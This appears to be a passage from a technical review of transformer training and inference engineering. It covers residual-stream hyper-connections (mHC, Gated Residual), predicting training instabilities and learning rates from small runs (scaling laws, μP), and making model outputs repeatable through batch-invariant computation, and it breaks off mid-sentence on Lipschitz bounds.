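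Those good results did not hold at larger scale. Free mixing brings back the problem that He and colleagues found in 2016, with a matrix in place of the factor $\lambda$. A signal that enters at one block reaches a later one through the product of all the mixing matrices in between. If each layer amplifies the signal by a factor of 1.1, the gain after 60 layers is about 300. If both the attention block and the feed-forward block in every layer have that gain, the total is about 93,000. A gain of 0.9 per layer leaves 0.2% of the signal after 60 layers.

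Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *mHC* that this happened at DeepSeek when they trained a 27-billion-parameter mixture of experts with four freely mixed streams. The loss surged unexpectedly around update 12,000, and the gradient norm became unstable. To measure amplification, they multiplied the mixing matrices together and took the largest sum of absolute values in any row (for the forward signal) or column (for the gradient). This measure is 1 for an ideal direct path, but it peaked at about 3,000 in this model. The model still beat an ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, so they aimed to keep the wider stream and remove the amplification.

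### Forcing the streams to average

DeepSeek's solution is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. It requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and that every row and every column adds up to 1:

$$M\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}, \qquad \mathbf{1}^\top M = \mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad M_{ij} \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Because each row adds up to 1, every new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, and no average can exceed the largest value that goes into it. Because each column adds up to 1, mixing also preserves the mean of the streams.

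The guarantee holds at any depth because the product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. If $A$ and $B$ are doubly stochastic, then $(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}) = A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, so each row of $AB$ sums to 1. The same argument works for the columns, and a product of non-negative matrices has no negative entries. So the product of 120 such matrices is still an averaging step. With a single stream, the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual connection.

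The network first computes an unrestricted matrix and then corrects it with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. The algorithm exponentiates every entry to make it positive, divides each column by its sum, then divides each row by its sum, and repeats the two divisions. For example, suppose exponentiation gives the matrix on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.50\\0.25&0.50\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.40\\0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

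After one round, each row adds up to 1, and the two columns add up to 0.93 and 1.07. After a second round, both column sums are within 0.5% of 1. DeepSeek uses 20 rounds. It also keeps the read weights between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel a signal.

In the 27-billion-parameter model, the constraint reduced the largest gain from about 3,000 to about 1.6. The gain is not exactly 1 because 20 rounds give only an approximate solution. The loss surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with the ordinary design. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8, free mixing 48.9 and mHC 51.0. The advantage in loss shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters.

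Hyper-connections need little extra arithmetic, but they move far more data between a processor and its memory. For each token and block, an ordinary residual connection reads $2C$ numbers and writes $C$, while a direct implementation of hyper-connections with four streams reads about $21C$ and writes about $13C$. DeepSeek's engineers combined several steps into single passes over memory and recomputed some values instead of storing them, which kept the added training time to 6.7%.

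*DeepSeek-V4* uses mHC with four streams in both of its models. In the larger one, which has 61 layers, each token's residual state holds 28,672 numbers. The loss spikes that DeepSeek's engineers traced to the experts occurred despite mHC, which guarantees only that mixing the streams does not amplify what is already in them. Its doubly stochastic matrices do not limit what a block writes into the streams, so the spikes do not contradict the guarantee.

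Averaging also makes the streams more alike. If each of two streams keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% from the other, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth at every step, and after 60 steps almost none of it is left. A network can avoid this by learning mixing matrices close to the identity, which leave every stream nearly unchanged, but then the matrices may be unnecessary.

### Reading through a gate

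Alibaba's Qwen Team removed the matrix. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes its replacement, the Gated Residual, which the team uses in a mixture of experts with 125 billion parameters. The design grew out of GatedNorm, a normalisation followed by a gate:

$$\mathrm{GatedNorm}(u) = \hat u \odot \sigma\big(W_2\,\phi(W_1 \hat u)\big), \qquad \hat u = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(u).$$

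Here $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in gated attention. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ pass the vector through a narrow middle layer, which keeps the number of parameters in the gate small. The gate can scale down each element of the normalised vector separately, depending on the token.

The Gated Residual applies the same idea to four streams. It normalises each stream $R_i$ to get $\hat R_i$, computes a gate $G_i$ for every element of every stream from all four together, and averages the results:

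$$x = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} G_i \odot \hat R_i, \qquad R_i \rightarrow R_i + s_i\, f(x).$$

Each write weight $s_i$ is a single number between 0 and 2. Nothing multiplies the old stream, so the direct path carries it unchanged, as in an ordinary residual network. The read step also replaces the block's usual normalisation.

The team compared four designs in models trained on 560 billion tokens, each with 25 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token. The average score covers nine benchmarks.

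| Residual design | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| mHC, weights computed for each token | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

Widening the stream accounts for most of the improvement in loss. Computing the weights for each token lowers the loss by only another 0.002 but adds 1.98 points to the average score, more than widening did, so loss alone understates the benefit of per-token weights.

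The last two rows are too close to rank. The Gated Residual scored higher on five of the nine benchmarks and dynamic mHC on four. With the Qwen Team's dimensions, the gate's two matrices together add as many parameters to every block as a full square matrix of the model's width, and these extra parameters may account for some of the small gain. The results better support the conclusion that the mixing matrix is unnecessary once the reading and writing are flexible enough, since the team found no significant improvement from adding it back. Almost all the benefit of finer control came from applying it to the read.

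Adding GatedNorm alone to an ordinary 28-layer model barely lowered the loss, from 1.789 to 1.787, while the Gated Residual reached 1.762. GatedNorm seems to help mainly with stability, since it made loss spikes much rarer in the team's stress tests. Attention Residuals, a 2026 design from Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, also reached 1.762. Each block in this design uses attention to choose among the outputs of all earlier blocks. Less resource-intensive versions that summarise groups of blocks did slightly worse.

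Without mixing, each stream is a plain sum of past outputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much every earlier block contributes to a later block's input. In a 20-layer model, one stream carried early information across many layers, while the other three carried information between nearby layers. The first layer's attention output supplied 13.8% of the input to the attention block in layer 15 (counting from 0), compared with 2.0% in a matching model with an ordinary stream. In all five models the researchers checked, exactly one stream had this long-range role. These measurements are direct evidence that wider streams reduce the dilution of early information in pre-norm networks.

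Memory traffic was another reason to drop the matrix. When a model generates text, moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. According to the Qwen Team, removing the mixing step saves one full read of the residual state per block. The team also stores the streams in an 8-bit format, which halves the traffic compared with BF16, with almost no loss of quality. The smaller format works because the gates keep the stored values in a narrow range.

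In another attempt to reduce memory traffic, the team restricted each block to the two streams with the highest gate values, because two of the four streams usually dominated at each block in trained models. They tried this both from the start of training and partway through. Loss and benchmark scores barely changed during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But quality dropped clearly after post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a useful assistant. Varying the restriction from layer to layer did not help, and the team abandoned the idea. The comparison between mHC and the Gated Residual also rests on pre-training results, so it may have missed differences that appear only after post-training.

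### Which parts are needed

In November 2026, Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested the read weights, write weights and mixing separately in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, fixing or removing each in turn. The researchers, mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which a billion are active. They reported an average score across five benchmarks.

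| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Free | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Free | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

Learned reading and writing is enough to get nearly all of the benefit, and so is free mixing. Doubly stochastic mixing on its own achieves nothing, and the mathematics explains why. The output of block $k$ reaches a later block $j$ with the weight

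$$c_{j,k} = r_j^\top\, M_{j-1} \cdots M_{k+1}\, w_k.$$

In the fixed version, every read weight is $1/n$ and every write weight is 1. Any doubly stochastic product then gives a weight of exactly 1, as in an ordinary residual connection. Preserving the mean keeps the signal steady, but mixing has no effect on a network that reads only the mean.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with DeepSeek's own tests, in which the mixing matrix looked essential. Xie and colleagues were testing unconstrained mixing when they found that it accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. The constraint they then added removes most of that benefit.

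The read and write weights have to be learned together. With no mixing and equal write weights, streams that start as copies stay identical, so the read weights can't select different information from them. Fixing only the write weights gave a loss of 1.678, no better than the ordinary design, and fixing only the read weights gave 1.676.

*GHC* (2026) calls the version without mixing Identity Hyper-Connections. Zhang and colleagues report that Tencent already uses it in a preview of its Hy4 model. In their own 30-billion-parameter models, mHC and the identity version both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for the ordinary design, and the average scores of the two versions differed by 0.1 points. Differences this small on individual benchmarks are probably noise, but two research groups have now found with different models that constrained mixing adds little.

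The Qwen Team and Zhang and colleagues disagree about memory traffic. Zhang and colleagues point out that an efficient program can mix the streams in the same pass that writes the block's output. By their count, mHC and the identity version then both move $18C$ numbers per token in each block. In training tests on eight-layer models, both added about 7% to running time at a width of 6,144. At a width of 1,024, mHC added 26.8% and the identity version 10.1%, because the mixing arithmetic takes a larger share of the running time in a small model. The saving the Qwen Team describes therefore depends on how engineers implement the mixing.

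To reduce the traffic itself, Zhang and colleagues designed SimpleHC, which has no mixing. It groups four consecutive blocks and computes their read and write weights from the state at the start of the group. The program reads the wide state once for all four blocks and updates it only at the end, so each block receives the outputs of earlier blocks in the group through small corrections. This halves the traffic to $9C$ and cuts the added training time to 2.4% at the largest width. The 30-billion-parameter version matched the loss of mHC. Leaving the corrections out of the 15-billion-parameter model raised its loss from 1.660 to 1.705.

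The researchers also trained 64-layer models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the reference learning rate. The gradient norm of mHC spiked to about 1.9 million, while SimpleHC and the identity version stayed stable. These are extreme conditions, and DeepSeek has trained a much larger model with mHC at normal settings. But the failure showed that the implementation of mHC does not always meet its guarantee. In one captured matrix, four sums that should each have been 1 were 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after 20 rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp, and the mixing step enlarged the typical value in the streams by 38%.

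In one early layer, a feed-forward block turned inputs with a typical size of 0.3 into outputs of about 23,000, so the mixing had not created the large values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why DeepSeek also clamps its experts. They found a second weakness in the backward pass. Because mHC computes its mixing matrix from the streams, gradients also flow through that computation, where the doubly stochastic constraint does not limit them. In one spike, this extra gradient was about nine times as large as the one through the matrix itself. The researchers could not determine whether the cause was the mathematics or rounding error.

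## Predicting the stability of a large run from small ones

Comparing designs at full size costs too much, so developers test them on much smaller models. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so training the K2 flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. One of the Qwen Team's comparison runs, with 3 billion active parameters and 560 billion tokens, took about 0.5% of that. Even so, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments account for most of the cost of developing a model, rather than final training runs.

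A small run is a useful substitute for a large one only if the large model's faults also appear in it. Developers also need a way to convert the small run's best settings, especially the learning rate, into settings for the large model.

### Provoking large-scale faults in small models

A small model trained at a high learning rate can fail in the same way as a large one. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this for two faults previously seen in large runs, growing attention logits and drifting output logits. The drift appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The known remedies, a form of QK-norm for the attention logits and z-loss for the output logits, also worked at small scale.

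To compare designs, the team trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and calculated its learning-rate sensitivity:

$$\text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \big[\min(\ell(\eta), \ell_0) - \ell^*\big].$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the best final loss at any of the rates, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training, which caps the penalty for a failed run. A design with low sensitivity trains well at almost any of these rates. QK-norm greatly lowered the sensitivity. With or without it, sensitivity rose with model size, and it rose faster with depth than with width.

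The team also predicted that a larger run would fail. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged, and a curve fitted to smaller models suggested that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When the team trained that model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

Tracking other quantities across model sizes revealed a less familiar problem with AdamW, which divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus a tiny constant, normally $10^{-8}$. In the largest models at the highest learning rates, the gradient had shrunk to about that size, so the constant made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

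To make these forecasts, researchers must know which quantity to watch. In addition, Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that interrupted the K2 flagship's training.

### Qwen's stress test

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes how the Qwen Team turned the high-learning-rate method into an acceptance test for its 2026 design. The test model was a mixture of experts with 28 layers and 25 billion parameters. The team held the learning rate at two or four times its best value throughout training, instead of lowering it over time as developers often do, to imitate the long period that a production run spends at its peak rate.

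The team counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded its median over a moving window of 201 updates by more than 0.1. Some jumps that exceed the K2 Team's threshold of $z = 5$ would be too small to count under Qwen's rule, since *K2-Horizon* describes a spike in which a jump of 0.18 corresponded to a $z$ of about 15. The team also recorded the largest activations and how often the gradient norm exceeded 0.5, the level above which the training system scales the gradient down (gradient clipping).

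To pass, the new recipe had to be at least as stable as the previous one, the Qwen3.5 design with AdamW, which had already worked at large scale. A relative criterion makes sense because nobody knows how many spikes at four times the best learning rate would mean trouble in a normal run.

At twice the best learning rate, the old recipe spiked 4.3 times per 10,000 updates. The two recipes with the Muon optimizer, one with the old design and one with the Gated Residual, each spiked 0.2 times per 10,000 updates. At four times the best learning rate, the old recipe spiked 183 times per 10,000 updates, and its gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold in 213 of 19,932 updates. The gradient norm never exceeded that threshold in either Muon run, and the run with the Gated Residual had no spikes.

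The optimizer changed along with the design, so the design alone does not explain the drop from 183 spikes to none. At twice the best learning rate, switching to Muon accounted for the whole improvement in the spike rate. The team therefore tested the gate separately, using AdamW at three times the best learning rate and keeping the structure and the order of the data fixed. Adding GatedNorm, the gated normalisation that the Gated Residual was developed from, cut the spike rate from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 updates and threshold crossings from 256 to 20.

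The team argues that a network training at a high learning rate needs some way to rescale its signals. Without a gate, it does this by developing extreme activations, which make it fragile. In the ungated model, these activations grew almost in proportion to the learning rate, while the spike rate grew much faster. With the gate, activations at three times the best learning rate were smaller than those without it at the normal learning rate. But activation size alone predicts spikes poorly. At twice the best learning rate, the Muon runs had larger activations than the AdamW run but far fewer spikes.

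The team then compared three runs at the learning rate of the production model, all with Muon, over their first 276 billion tokens.

| Design | Median gradient norm | Level exceeded in 0.1% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 design | 0.097 | 0.298 |
| The same with the Gated Residual | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Full new design | 0.043 | 0.066 |

Only the ungated run crossed the clipping threshold. Adding the Gated Residual also lowered the loss by 0.026. The 125-billion-parameter production model completed training without a loss spike and did not need QK-clip or clamps on the experts. This is good evidence that the stress test favoured the right design. It doesn't show that the old design would have failed, because the comparison covered only the early part of training.

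### Scaling laws for the settings

A scaling law is a formula fitted to small runs and used to forecast larger ones. The most common form gives the loss for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N, D) = \epsilon + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss that no amount of scale would remove, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Developers fit similar laws for the best learning rate and batch size. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), mostly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained mixtures of experts with 550 million to 3 billion parameters for *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* and found

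$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}.$$

Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. If the data grows in proportion to the model, the exponents for the two effects add up, and the best learning rate scales as model size to the power −0.57. That is close to the K2 Team's exponent of −0.5, which came from sweeps with a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

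The Qwen Team refitted its laws for predicting batch size and learning rate after changing the design and optimizer. For a model with 156 billion parameters trained on 419 billion tokens, the new laws gave twice the old batch size and 2.6 times the old learning rate. The new settings lowered the loss by 0.0078 and raised the average benchmark score from 56.4 to 60.6. Raising or lowering the learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ changed the loss by less than 0.001, and none of the runs spiked. A more stable design can thus make training more efficient by allowing larger updates.

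Fitting such a law takes more care than researchers often assume. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They could not recover the law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. They recovered it imprecisely with 64 and needed 256 to recover it accurately. In the smallest models, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Small models are therefore easier to tune poorly, which can make a good design look bad.

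This result may be compatible with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises with scale, because larger models may have more good settings and still fail sooner when the learning rate is too high. Wortsman and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and included learning rates high enough to make models diverge, whereas Lourie and colleagues increased data along with model size and examined how much of the search space was nearly optimal.

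With enough tuning, experiments on small models can settle design questions. Lourie and colleagues reproduced the finding that pre-norm works better than post-norm as models grow, which had taken the field years to establish. They trust such trends more than exact forecasts of loss, because small errors compound when a fitted law is extended to larger models.

### Maximal update parametrisation

Another approach is to define the settings so that their best values stay the same as the model grows. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, does this for width. The basic rule follows from one layer with $n$ inputs:

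$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Suppose every input $x_j$ has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their signs differ, so the terms partly cancel, and the sum is typically only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term. The output therefore has a typical size of $\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1$ at any width.

An update behaves differently. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at output $i$. Optimizers such as Adam and AdamW rescale it, so each weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

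$$\Delta W_{ij} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j).$$

The change in the output on the same input is then

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx -\eta\, n\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

Now every term has the same sign, so nothing cancels and the change grows in proportion to $n$. The learning rate must fall as $1/n$ to keep the change constant.

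For example, at a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, one update changes the output by about 0.26. At the K2 flagship's width of 6,144, the same learning rate would change it by about 6.1, several times the size of the output. Dividing the rate by 24, to about 0.00004, brings the change back to 0.26. The K2 Team's rule has the same form when depth is fixed. The number of parameters $N$ then grows roughly as the square of the width $n$, so $1/\sqrt{N}$ falls roughly as $1/n$.

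Other parts of the network need different rules. Looking up a token in the embedding table involves no sum over the width, so the table's learning rate can stay constant as the width grows. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), at the University of Maryland, list the differences from a standard scheme in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*.

| Setting | Standard | μP |
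|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden layers | $\propto 1/n$ | $\propto 1/n$ |
| Learning rate of the embedding | $\propto 1/n$ | Constant |
| Learning rate of normalisation gains | $\propto 1/n$ | Constant |
| Initial variance of output weights | $\propto 1/n$ | $\propto 1/n^2$ |
| Attention logit | $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k}$ | $q \cdot k/d_k$ |

The last rule follows the same logic as the first. Queries and keys become aligned during training, so their dot product grows as $d_k$, whereas that of unrelated vectors grows as $\sqrt{d_k}$.

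*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced μTransfer, a method that tunes a small model and copies the settings to a large one. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings from a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the training.

Later work extended the method beyond width. One popular rule for depth multiplies each block's output by $1/m$ before adding it to the residual stream, where $m$ is how many times deeper the large model is than the small one. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes transfer across depth as uncontested for this rule but unsettled for others. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) discusses an alternative in which the learning rate is proportional to depth to the power $-3/2$, so doubling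 the depth cuts it by about 65%. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings also change with the number of training tokens, so the length of training needs its own correction.

### Where transfer works and where it fails

The theory behind μP rests on assumptions that real runs violate. It takes the width to infinity while the number of updates and the data stay fixed, and it assumes that updates line up fully with the activations, as in the derivation above. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that this alignment is low early in training and never complete. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard scheme, in models with up to about a billion parameters. Most of μP's benefit came from the embedding's learning rate. Keeping that rate constant made the standard scheme about as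 good as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the instability. Surprisingly, training one layer too slowly can destabilise a whole run, and the researchers suggest that developers may have overlooked this cause.

Zhou and colleagues found that μTransfer did worse than their fitted law for the learning rate. They tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and transferred its settings to models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, which they trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the models with the fitted rate scored higher. After a further 100 billion tokens at a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on the knowledge test MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μTransfer.

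They attribute this to QK-norm. μP is meant to stop activations from growing with width, but in their models the attention logits did not grow with width even under the standard scheme. When they left QK-norm out of the calculation, the growth reappeared. Separate learning rates for different parts of the network, including the embedding, brought no significant gain. Differences in architecture may explain why this conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's result.

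A design change can also stop the best learning rate from carrying over between model sizes, as happened with nGPT, a normalised transformer, until researchers revised its parametrisation. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), μP has been tested on ordinary transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters in the original work and 10 billion in a later study. The K2 flagship is more than 35 times as large.

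Successfully transferring a learning rate from small models doesn't guarantee a stable large run. In the tests by Wortsman and colleagues, μP kept the best learning rate steady across widths but didn't reduce sensitivity to the learning rate or remove the need for QK-norm. The K2 flagship, whose learning rate came from a scaling rule, still needed 40 rollbacks.

### What small runs miss

Some faults take a long time to develop. Qwen's most extreme stress run lasted about 20,000 updates, while the K2 flagship's most persistent series of spikes began almost 200,000 updates into its first phase. A high learning rate can speed up faults that depend on the size of the updates, but it may not reveal one that needs a particular batch of text or a slow build-up of rounding error. Zhou and colleagues found that activations inside the network, especially attention logits, changed much more with the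 amount of training data than with model size. A small model trained briefly may therefore be a worse substitute for the large run than one trained for longer.

An accurate forecast of loss also does not predict what the model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, but the Qwen Team's results do not fit a strict version of this. When the team enlarged its model's lookup table for short sequences of tokens tenfold, the loss fell from 1.553 to 1.526 and scores on Chinese knowledge tests rose, but the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 37.4 to 35.3.

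The link is even weaker across studies. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable scaling law for most of the tasks it examined, and Lourie and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes abilities that appear suddenly at scale, tasks on which larger models do worse, and others where performance falls before it rises. Forecasts can work in controlled settings, where accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

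A model's behavior is harder to forecast than its benchmark scores, because some faults appear only after post-training. The Qwen Team tried removing positional encoding from its full-attention layers. This made little difference during pre-training, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. Neither a loss curve nor a stress test of pre-training would have revealed the problem.

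Small models can also develop faults of their own. The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, so it added a short training stage to correct this. A developer who judged a design only by its smallest version might reject it for a fault that the large model would not have.

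## Making outputs repeatable and limiting sudden changes

A model that trained without trouble can still give different answers to the same question, change its answer sharply when the input changes slightly, or slip out of character in a long conversation. Engineers have tried to prevent each of these problems by changing how the network computes its responses.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

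Language models normally choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they have computed. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by always selecting the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

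The differences come from rounding, which can make the result of an addition depend on its order:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

Near $10^{20}$, even a 64-bit floating-point format can represent only multiples of 16,384, so adding 0.1 to a number that large has no effect. Language models add up long lists of numbers in much less precise formats.

The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size of the batch. Many engineers assumed the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the problem when a model generates text, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results.

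*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that adds four numbers for each request. With only one request, the program splits the numbers between two processor cores to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, there is enough work for both cores, so each core adds one request's numbers in sequence, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's result. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

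The effect is large enough to disturb benchmark results. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the processors also affect outputs. Reasoning models are affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

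### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which the order can vary: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention was the hardest to rewrite. When a token attends to 1,000 earlier ones, ordinary programs divide the work into equal parts and choose the number of parts according to how busy the processor is. The new program instead fixes the part size, for example at 256 tokens, which gives three parts of 256 and a last part of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

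Batch-invariant programs are slower because they can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Generating 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention program. Zhao and colleagues found that one generation step with 32 requests slowed from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every request had to use the slower programs.

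Two designs from 2026 avoid most of this slowdown. CoRun, from Nanjing University and Tencent, keeps the fast programs but always gives them batches of the same shape. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a fixed size while generating the replies. This shortens the 88.4-millisecond generation step to 32.6 milliseconds. Detent finds the few values that influence which fast program is chosen and fixes them in advance. This works because many of these programs are already batch-invariant, and only the choice among them depends on the batch. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary system, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes.

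DeepSeek went furthest and built batch invariance into both the training and the use of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Its engineers wrote two attention programs, one for full batches and one for leftover work, that add numbers in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the added overhead in generating text as negligible. It also reports that repeatable training makes the numerical cause of a loss spike easier to trace, because engineers can reproduce the spike exactly.

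Elsewhere the technique is widely available but seems to be less widely used. vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, both offer it. But according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation, the feature is still in beta and users have to switch it on. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described repeatable generation as largely confined to debugging and verification.

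The existing modes also don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split up prompts, and how it reused earlier computations. They tested two configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches of every kind tested, including those caused by the batch alone, though a mismatch in the last bit may not change the text. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models, so users should check that list first. The researchers' own system, verified with computer-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

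Even a working system guarantees repeatable outputs only under fixed conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the processor type, software, number format and division of work among processors all stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in any of these from their guarantee. Repeatable outputs can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a system that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly deterministic.

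Repeatability can help with training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's responses and another recomputes their probabilities to update the model. If the two programs round differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. Xin and colleagues found that on an ordinary system, the two programs' probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. In one of their tests, training collapsed on the ordinary system but stayed stable when the programs matched exactly. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same contrast, but its training also stayed stable with a standard statistical correction for the mismatch, so exact matching is not always necessary.

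### Limiting how far a change can grow

Batch invariance removes rounding differences between runs, but it does nothing about a real change in the input. To limit the effect of such changes, engineers can build a network with a known Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $L$ if

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2.

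When layers run one after another, their bounds multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change have a combined bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The true constant may be far smaller, because the change one layer amplifies most is rarely the one the next layer amplifies most.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how such a bound becomes a guarantee for a classifier, a network that gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, no change in the input smaller than

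$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

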